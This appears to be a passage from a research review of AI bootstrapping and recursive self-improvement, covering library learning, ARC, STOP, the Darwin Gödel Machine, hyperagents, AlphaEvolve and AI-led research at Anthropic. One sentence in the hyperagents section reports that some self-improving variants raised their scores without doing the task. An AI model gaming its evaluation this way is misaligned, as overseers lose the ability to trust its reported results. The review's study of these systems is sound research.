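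LEGO-Prover's creators had already defended it by saying that many lemmas could not be reused directly but were "very helpful as reference examples". Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring how much of each lemma reappeared in a proof, even with changes. The lemmas LEGO-Prover retrieved did resemble parts of the proofs it then wrote. But they were no more likely than other stored lemmas to resemble parts of two different proofs, so each seemed to help with only one problem.

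A simpler explanation for LEGO-Prover's higher scores is that it used more computation. Each attempt used about six times as much as an attempt by the simpler system it had beaten, or 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. The table compares accuracy with and without a library, first using the original style of comparison and then with equal computation.

| System and model | Original comparison: with / without library | Equal computation: with / without library |
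|---|---|---|
| TroVE, CodeLlama | 20% / 12% | 25% / 24% |
| LEGO-Prover, GPT-4o | 29.3% / 23.1% | 23.8% / 23.1% |
| LEGO-Prover, o3-mini | 27.8% / 19.4% | 15.3% / 19.4% |
| LEGO-Prover, GPT-4o-mini | 25.8% / 35.9% | 17.5% / 35.9% |

The 25% for TroVE also reflects a correction by Sesterhenn and colleagues to how TroVE selected its final answer. The GPT-4o tests used only a fifth of the problems and the o3-mini tests only a tenth, so small differences in those rows mean little.

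Language models may still be able to learn libraries despite these results. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already contained most of what the questions had in common. The systems also had no equivalent of DreamCoder's compression step, which rejects a piece of code unless it saves more space than its definition takes up. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend adding a symbolic method of this kind, as LILO does, or training models specifically to write reusable code.

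### How people build on earlier ideas

People do reuse earlier ideas, and experiments show how much this depends on the order in which they encounter them. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) showed participants "magic eggs" that changed the length of a stick. The new length was the number of stripes on the egg times the old length, minus the number of spots. An egg with three stripes and one spot would turn a stick of two segments into one of five.

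One group saw three examples with only stripes, then three with both stripes and spots. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order. Although both groups could see all six examples at the end, 37.8% of the first group described the correct rule, compared with 6% of the second. In the first group, 79% of those who worked out the multiplication early went on to find the whole rule.

Starting with the hard examples hurt learning even after people saw the easy ones. In the second group, 89% began with a complicated guess, and half of these people then kept it or made it more complicated. Zhao and colleagues reproduced such effects with a model that stores useful ideas and then treats them as single building blocks. The first ideas a bootstrapping system stores can therefore hinder its later learning as well as help it.

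People may also reuse ways of changing programs. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner called MPL that searches over programs that revise other programs. If MPL is given an example in which [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], one operation stores the example as a crude program, another splits it into a separate rule for each number, and a third merges these rules into a general one that repeats every item.

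On 100 such puzzles, MPL found better explanations in 5,000 steps than a similar learner without these operations found in five million. Its results also matched those of 389 people more closely than the other models' did. With only 50 steps per example, it learned at a rate within the human range. But Rule and colleagues chose its revision operations, and MPL never added to them. It did badly where they didn't fit, finding recursive solutions to recursive problems in only 34.4% of runs. The experiment is evidence that good revision operations greatly reduce search, but a bootstrapping system would still have to discover them.

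### The ARC puzzles

The best-known test of learning new rules from few examples is ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each task in its first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so a solver can't reuse its earlier answers, but methods it stored from earlier tasks might help.

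*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) applies bootstrapping to ARC-AGI-1. Its system, SOAR, has a language model write 3,000 Python programs for each task and then make 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones. SOAR chooses an answer by a vote over the programs' outputs. It then trains the model on the model's own attempts, including the failures. A program that turns the grid red when it should turn it blue still correctly solves the task of turning it red, so SOAR relabels it as a solution to that task. The trained model then searches again.

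This stores experience in the model's weights instead of a library. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved at successive stages.

| Model | Search without training | Trained on its own programs | Trained on programs from all five models | After practice on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
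| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

In the last stage, SOAR saw the test tasks but not their answers. Combining the votes of all five models solved 52%.

Learning on early tasks clearly made later ones easier here. But the largest gains came from adding programs from the other models and from more rounds of training, so little of the improvement came from a single model training on its own programs. The gains also shrank from round to round. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, solved 38.25% of the tasks without this training and with only one program per task, slightly more than the smallest Qwen model solved after all its training and thousands of attempts.

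Scores have risen a lot since then. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at 20 cents a task. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next winner reached 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. He attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt to each task as they work on it. The scores don't separate the effect of this adaptation from the effect of better base models.

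ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The best contest entry scored 72.56%. Tests of OpenAI's models outside the contest show the effect of reuse more clearly, because researchers ran the same model with different scaffolds (the code and tools around it). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a standard scaffold that lets the model keep notes during a game. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold.

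An earlier OpenAI model showed the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. So a model's earlier work can make the later levels of a game much easier, but this doesn't show that finishing one game helps with the next. The base model also matters, since the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with a scaffold of this type.

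### When a library pays for itself

The best controlled test of reuse between tasks is a robotics study, *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It had five language models write control programs for 330 simulated tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Each model worked both with an empty library and with one it had built on earlier tasks. The time limit was the same either way, and a separate program graded the results on starting positions the model had not seen.

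The library helped most when a model could already solve some of the tasks. For models that succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without it, the library raised the success rate by 12 percentage points on average. The gain was only 3 points for models that usually failed, because they saved little that was worth reusing, and 0.9 points where success was already above 80%. This is encouraging for bootstrapping, but it suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before its library is much use, and that the benefit shrinks once it has mastered a set of tasks.

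The contents of the library mattered as much as the model. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with a library it wrote itself, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. Sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects. General routines for gripping and moving carried over to new tasks, unlike solutions to individual tasks. For example, 66 later programs used one method of picking up a bowl by its rim.

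In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 practised without knowing which tasks it would face. Wang and colleagues saved its general-purpose program at four stages and tested each version on scenes it had never explored. The success rate rose from 5.8% for the first version to 22.5% for the last. The last version solved 52% of the tasks in those scenes that needed only routines already known to work, but 1% of those that needed a new one. Practice made it much easier to combine old skills in new ways but barely helped with problems that needed a new skill.

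Mistakes carried over as well. In one run, the system wrote a faulty test for whether the robot had placed an object correctly, and stored the test's result as a fact. The test later reported 699 successes, 91% of them false, and the robot usually stopped trying after a reported success. That run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5% and 23.6%. A stricter rule for what enters the library can prevent some of these mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system called ASPIRE that stores a repair only after a fresh agent has reproduced its success.

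Even a library without mistakes has to earn back its cost. Suppose it takes *C* minutes to build and *r* minutes to consult on each task, and saves *s* minutes on the fraction *p* of tasks where something in it is useful. Over *n* tasks, it saves time only if

*n*(*ps* − *r*) > *C*

For example, a library might take 100 minutes to build and two minutes per task to consult, and save 20 minutes on every fifth task. It then saves a net two minutes per task on average, so it breaks even after 50 tasks. If it fills up with rarely useful entries and takes five minutes to consult, it loses a minute per task and never breaks even. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) identifies the same problem in language-model agents, where loading a growing set of skills adds expense, delay and distraction. Some newer systems therefore retrieve only the parts of a skill that a task needs, which keeps *r* low, just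 as DreamCoder's network kept *b* low.

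## Whether a better program-writer goes on to write better program-writers

With a good library, solved tasks make later ones easier, but the procedure that writes the programs usually stays the same. Several systems now rewrite that procedure as well. They use an improver, which takes a program as input and returns a version meant to score higher. An improver is also a program, so it can take its own code as input. If the new version is better at improving programs, including improvers, the gains could compound.

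### A test for compounding

A rising score is not enough to show compounding, because a fixed improver that keeps trying will also find better programs over time. A proper test freezes the improver from round *k* and gives it new tasks. Its ancestor from round 0 gets the same tasks, starting programs and language model, and the same amount of computation. Let *u*(*s*) be the score of a starting program *s*, and *Iₖ*(*s*) the program that improver *k* makes from it. The improver's ability is then

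*qₖ* = average over the new tasks of *u*(*Iₖ*(*s*)) − *u*(*s*)

If *qₖ* is higher than *q*₀, the later improver is better at improving programs. Unless both improvers get equal computation, the later one could win just by making more attempts, as LEGO-Prover did against a simpler system.

Even a better improver may be heading for a ceiling. Suppose the first round raises *q* by *d* points, and each later round raises it by *r* times as much as the round before. The total gain is

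*S* = *d* + *dr* + *dr*² + *dr*³ + …

Multiplying by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − *rS* = *d*. For any *r* below 1, this means that

*S* = *d*/(1 − *r*)

If *d* is 12 and *r* is 0.5, the rounds add 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. Four rounds add 22.5 points, and the total can never exceed 24. If *r* is 0.9, the limit is 120 points. If *r* is 1, there is no limit, and above 1 each round adds more than the last. Turing's atomic pile behaves the same way, with *r* as the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces.

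Comparing a late improver with the first can show that *q* has risen, but estimating *r* requires at least three generations. If *q* is 10 at the start, 22 after ten rounds and 28 after twenty, the second ten rounds added half as much as the first ten.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built around GPT-4. Its very simple seed improver takes a program and a function that scores it, prompts the language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best.

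To improve the improver, STOP needs a way to score one. It uses the average score of the programs an improver produces on a set of tasks:

*û*(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Here *u* is a task's scoring function, *s* its starting program and *L* the language model. In each round, the current improver receives its own source code as the program to improve, and *û* as the function that scores it:

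*Iₜ* = *Iₜ*₋₁(*û*, *Iₜ*₋₁, *L*)

The weights of *L* never change, so STOP improves only the scaffold. Zelikman and colleagues therefore do not call it full recursive self-improvement.

In the main experiment, the programs had to learn parity from noisy examples. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether certain positions, unknown to the program, contained an odd number of ones, and some of the labels were wrong. Average accuracy on unseen instances rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%.

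STOP's self-improvement loop can help a strong model but harm a weak one. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its changes did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver, whose code was longer. When most changes were harmful, STOP sometimes selected an improver that returned every program unchanged, and progress stopped.

GPT-4's improvers used several well-known search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and extending each one. One improver from the tenth round kept its three best solutions and switched between refining them and trying something new, depending on which had worked better.

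Zelikman and colleagues also took an improver from the fourth round and tested it on five new tasks without changing it further.

| New task | Starting program | Seed improver | Fourth-round improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
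| Dividing a network into two parts | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The average gain over the starting program is 18 points for the seed and 39 for its descendant, so *q* roughly doubled. This is good evidence that an improver can learn something general from work on a single task. But Zelikman and colleagues picked one of the better improvers. Improvers like the tenth-round one also work in repeated rounds, while the seed requests candidates only once, so some of the advantage may come from extra computation. The comparison includes only two improvers, so it gives no estimate of *r*.

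### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil everything that follows. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests, keeps an archive of coding agents instead. It starts with a single agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. A high score makes an agent more likely to be picked and having many working offspring makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
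2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a child.
3. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents on one of the two benchmarks attempt another 140.
4. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

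The first agent was a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit files. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the success rate on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Later agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and could make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

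Two altered versions of the system show what the gains depended on. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, even after better agents had been produced. Results rose at first but soon levelled off. This is close to a test for compounding, because the only planned difference from the full system was which agent made the modifications. However, the full system may also have used more computation per modification, since its agents could learn to make several attempts. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one poor change made later progress harder. In the full system, the best agent from the SWE-bench run descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents.

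The new scaffold also worked with other models. It solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up from 19.0% with the first scaffold, and 33.0% with o3-mini, up from 23.0%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. None of these tests measured how well an agent improves other agents.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that an agent's programming score also measures its ability to improve itself, since self-modification is a programming task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine drops this assumption and judges agents by their descendants' results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity, after the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task instead of between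 rounds.

### Hyperagents

Outside programming, an agent can get better at a task, such as writing poems, without getting better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed, human-written procedure, designed for programming, to decide what an agent should change next.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent, the improver, that modifies both parts. The system keeps the archive, the frozen language model, and fixed rules for choosing parents and scoring children.

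In one experiment, agents worked on two tasks in the same run: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot task, they practised writing rewards for walking forward, then had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible, for which jumping works better than standing tall. The table shows median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each.

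| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first improver kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did not perform significantly differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted, so self-modification roughly replaced that human work. On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original machine.

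Zhang and colleagues then ran something very close to the test for compounding. They froze improvers that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent for a new task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| What moved to the new task | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The evolved task agent only | 0.100 |
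| The evolved improver only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |
| Both, from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the improver, which makes this the clearest evidence so far that self-modification can produce a better improver for an unrelated task. The evolved improvers had written themselves a tool for tracking scores and a memory for conclusions from earlier rounds. In one entry, the system wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

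However, the gap between 0.630 and 0.0 exaggerates the difference in ability. The first agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its language model could not grade mathematics. Fixing the format would have raised the score a lot at once, so some of the 0.630 must come from that fix. Still, the first improver's failure to make it in 50 rounds is a real weakness.

The results were less dramatic in longer runs with improvers that could keep changing themselves. After 200 rounds, systems that started with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience saved time but didn't clearly raise the final level. A run that started with a human-designed grader raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

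Zhang and colleagues write that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey of the field, Wu, Xu and colleagues find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that none has shown reliable acceleration. Some variants in experiments of this kind have raised their scores without doing the task.

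### Learning from earlier versions or picking the best

The best of several independent attempts is usually better than the first, so a series of rounds can look like learning even if nothing carries over from one round to the next. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with programs that control a simulated two-armed robot. A language model either repaired the previous version of a program or wrote a new one from scratch. The repaired version was better in all eight comparisons.

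But when Bai and colleagues compared repair with the best of a matching number of fresh attempts, repair won only five times out of eight. If the two methods were equally good, repair would still win at least five times in about 36% of such experiments. A smaller test suggested that repair's advantage over a single rewrite came mostly from having the old program to work from, and a little from feedback on that program's performance.

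The model's repair procedure never changed, so this experiment tests whether good code accumulates, not whether improvements compound. It would be useful to apply the same control to improvers: given the same total computation, an improver from round 80 should beat the best of 80 improvers written independently by the first one. If it doesn't, the chain of self-modifications has added nothing beyond what selection alone could provide.

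### The ceiling on a fixed language model

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents all leave the language model's weights alone. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that self-revision must level off whenever the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. Suppose that the quality of a program starts at *V*₀ and that nothing within the agent's reach has a quality above *B*. If round *t* adds a gain of *ηₜ*, then

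*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀

If an agent keeps improving forever but its total gain is limited, its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 40% on a benchmark can gain at most 60 points, so it cannot gain a whole point per round for more than 60 rounds. Each gain doesn't have to be a fixed fraction of the last, as it would be in a geometric series. Progress could even accelerate for a while under this ceiling, with gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 points before they shrink.

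An agent may be able to escape this limit for a while by improving its scaffold. For example, it might write a script that tests each part of a program in isolation, then use it to check changes that it could not check before. This expands the set of changes the agent can reach without altering the model's weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools extend what the hands can do without making them more skilful. They assume that every frozen model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise, so going further requires new weights or a new architecture.

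Using more agents doesn't remove the ceiling either. If the system picks the best answer from several agents on a task, it can do no better than the best of them could on that task. Voting can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In an experiment with 30 agents built on one family of models, more than half failed on the same 23 of 55 tasks, so a vote would have failed on those too.

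The mathematics is sound, but it does not show which limit applies in practice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had agents revise their solutions to 55 real software problems over four rounds, with 1,650 runs in total. The gains shrank towards zero, as predicted, but the problems still unsolved were also the harder ones. The amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next in 401 real programming sessions with AI, and also in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. The data are consistent with either a fixed set of reachable changes or ordinary work that is nearly finished.

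The argument also depends on a measure of quality that has a maximum. A percentage score always has one, so its gains must eventually shrink even if the system's ability keeps growing. Measures such as the length of the longest task an agent can finish have no obvious maximum. The argument applies to one frozen model at a time, so a loop that also trains the next model could keep raising the limit.

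### Scaffolds, weights and learning algorithms

An AI system can pass an improvement on to its successor in several ways, and each has its own limits.

| What improves | Example | What later rounds inherit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold | STOP, Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents | better tools, prompts and procedures for the same model | what the frozen model can do |
| The weights | SOAR, which trains a model on its own programs | a model that has learned from earlier attempts | the information in those attempts and the test results |
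| The speed of training | AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini | cheaper training runs | the speed of the hardware |
| The learning algorithm | DiscoRL | more learning from the same computation | unknown |

SOAR's gains shrank from round to round, and the learning rule that DiscoRL found did not go on to discover its own successor.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code with language models, comes closer to a closed loop. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it then takes programs from a database, has a language model modify them, compiles and scores the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps programs that differ in features such as length or complexity, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. *Mathematical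 exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) uses the same loop to search for mathematical constructions.

According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has also improved data-centre scheduling, circuit designs and kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one such kernel, for matrix multiplication, 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so they helped make their successors faster to train.

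A saving of 1% is useful at this scale but adds little to a bootstrapping loop. Halving the training time would take about 69 such savings in a row, and they would become harder to find because no kernel can run faster than its chip allows. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) argues that most compounding will therefore have to come from better learning algorithms. Anyone who later trains a model can use a better algorithm, whatever chips they have.

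### Whether models can invent better ways to learn

Language models can invent algorithms. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* credits AlphaEvolve with new, provably correct algorithms. One of them multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied recursively, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method using a starting program and an evaluator that people supplied.

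A program's discovery of a new method of multiplying matrices removes one old reason for doubting that programs can bootstrap, the belief that machines could only rearrange methods people had already found. But checking such a method takes only some algebra and a count of its multiplications. Testing whether a learning algorithm is better usually requires training models with it, and the answer may depend on the data and the size of the model.

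Chi and colleagues tested how well AI agents do this harder kind of work using AI4AI-Bench, which contains ten real research projects, each with its own training algorithm. The algorithms include reinforcement learning, learning from human preferences, and removing weights from a network to make it smaller. An agent has four hours with one GPU to change the code and try its ideas on a quick test. Its final code then runs from the beginning for up to twelve hours, and an evaluator that the agent cannot access scores the result.

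The scores run from 0, for a model that has learned nothing, to 1, for a perfect result. The project's original algorithm scores 0.1. Six systems, in 29 configurations, averaged 0.166. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm's score to a perfect one. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model.

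The scale somewhat understates the agents' ability, because a perfect score on one task requires a model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which no learning algorithm could achieve. It less easily explains the number of attempts that made things worse. The tests date from August 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

Of the 263 submissions that made a classifiable change, 141 altered only settings such as the length of training or the learning rate. The other 122 changed the learning method, for instance by giving the model a new objective or a new source of feedback. Their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not have caused all of the difference. Between the lowest and highest settings for reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8%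 to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The agents' most successful submissions were inventive, but sometimes specific to the task. On a reinforcement learning task, several submissions reached a perfect score without using reinforcement learning. The agents instead generated many puzzles, computed the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. This works very well for puzzles that a program can solve exactly, but it would not help with a task whose best moves nobody can compute.

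On another task, an agent had to combine 72 trained networks into one. It first built a way to test combinations in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to compare five methods. This is a small case of compounding within a single four-hour session, because the first improvement made later ones much quicker to find.

AI4AI-Bench covers only one round of improvement, because none of the improved algorithms trained the agent that made the next attempt. To test whether improvements compound, researchers would use an agent's algorithm to train a new agent, then measure whether the new agent designs better learning algorithms than the first one did.

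### AI research inside an AI company

AI companies come closest to this full loop, since they use models to help build the models' successors. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1% in February.

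IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. AI is "leading" when it does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none was fully autonomous.

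Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and dividing the research into tasks differently could give a different total. The change since February is more informative than the exact level, provided that Anthropic measured both months the same way. Other evidence also indicates rapid progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

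But a larger share of the work doesn't translate directly into faster research. Suppose 26% of the work took 26% of the time, and Claude now did it instantly. If the rest still took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. AI also speeds up some of the remaining work, so the real figure could be higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

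The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure compounding either, since it could rise quickly because people made better models or the company bought more chips. Progress would compound only if Claude's own research made the next Claude a better researcher than it would otherwise have been, by a margin that doesn't shrink with each generation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. That is weak evidence against a ceiling, because growth that later levels off can look exponential early on.

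## What a rigorous theory of bootstrapping would have to prove

Trends cannot show that a self-improving system will keep improving, but a theorem could, at least for a stated kind of system. It would have to establish:

- which class of tasks the learner can handle;
- how many examples and how much computing time it needs, with constants small enough for real machines;
- that what it learns on early tasks speeds up later learning;
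- why the system can trust code it has rewritten;
- that the gains its evaluator measures are still real after many rounds.

A theorem has to exclude some tasks or guarantee less on them. One example is a task that gives a reward only for typing the right 40-bit password. It takes a few lines to describe, but any learner needs about 550 billion attempts on average. Another is a choice between two identical doors, one of which locks behind the learner for good. No learner can find out which door to avoid without risking being trapped.

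### Learning a bias from many tasks

The standard theory of learning is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The learner gets examples and a fixed set of hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the lowest in the set. The choice of set is the learner's inductive bias. Baxter (2011, first published in 2000) points out in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* that this theory does not allow for a learner that finds its own bias. The ideal set for a single task contains only the correct hypothesis, so finding that set is the same problem as learning the task.

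In *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, Baxter (2020) assumes an environment, which is a probability distribution over related tasks. In handwriting recognition, for example, recognising each character is a separate task, and a step that straightens tilted characters helps with all of them. The learner sees examples of *n* tasks and picks a set of hypotheses that works well across them. Baxter defines learning to learn as the ability to learn new tasks from the environment after seeing enough examples of enough tasks.

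He worked out the numbers for neural networks that share a set of features across tasks. Let *a* be the number of examples a task needs if the right features are already known, and let *b* measure the complexity of the possible feature sets. Up to constant factors, the learner needs *b* tasks to find features that suit new tasks too, and the number of examples it needs of each task is

*a* + *b*/*n*

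If *a* is 20 and *b* is 10,000, a learner with one task needs 10,020 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 120 per task, and with 10,000 tasks only 21. The total number of examples needed to find the features stays the same, but it is divided among more tasks. Baxter describes an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was then used to learn 2,600 others.

These bounds prove that learning early tasks can reduce the number of examples needed for later ones, which is one of the things a theory of bootstrapping has to prove. But they don't cover computing time, which Baxter mentions as a separate line of enquiry. They also assume that the environment stays the same, whereas a bootstrapping system that invents its own tasks keeps changing it. The number of examples needed for a new task never falls below *a*, and the theory doesn't show that a learner that has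 found the right features gets better at finding the next set.

### Few examples, too many programs

If the hypotheses are short programs, a learner needs surprisingly little data. Suppose it has to choose among all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits by testing them on *m* fresh examples. For any one program, the probability that its measured error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2*m*ε²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one of the programs is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large. Setting that to 1% and solving for *m* gives

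*m* = (1,000 ln 2 + ln 200)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.05, this is about 140,000 examples, enough to put every program's measured error within 5 percentage points of its true error with 99% confidence. The winner's measured error may be 5 points too low and the best program's 5 points too high, so the winner's true error is within 10 points of the best. Reducing that gap to 5 points takes about 560,000 examples. If some program makes no mistakes, about 14,000 examples are enough to find one with an error below 5%.

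Testing every 1,000-bit program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, about 10³⁰¹. Doubling the programs' length roughly doubles the number of examples needed but squares the number of runs.

Gradient descent avoids this search, but it can need far more data. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) shows this for parity, where *k* hidden positions out of *n* determine the label. A form of gradient descent that uses each example only through *b*-bit numbers needs at least about √*N*/2ᵇ examples to reach 25% error, where *N* is the number of ways to choose the hidden positions. With 100 positions, 50 of them hidden, and 16-bit numbers, the bound is about five billion examples, up to a constant factor.

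Singhal and colleagues try to avoid both problems by using a language model. The model proposes programs after seeing some training examples, a computer runs them on held-out examples, and the method selects the program with the fewest errors. It often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples. In the task of recognising prime numbers, the model began with simple rules about digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to test whether a number is prime.

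The statistics also become easier. If the model proposes 1,000 programs without seeing the validation examples, then by the formula above, only about 9,800 validation examples are needed to choose a program within 5 points of the best one proposed. But this guarantee covers only the proposed programs, and no theorem limits how many proposals the model needs before a good one appears. Miller–Rabin was almost certainly in its training data. The language model shortens the search, but nobody can yet calculate in advance by how much.

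### Competing with the best short learner

*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) notes that if one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, no fast learner can always match the best neural network of reasonable size, whatever the data. A network of modest size can compute a cipher with the secret key stored in its weights, and a fast learner that predicted its outputs would have broken the cipher.

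Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if every fast algorithm fails, on a noticeable fraction of strings, to find the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a set time. So if ciphers are secure, finding the shortest program that quickly produces given data must often be hard.

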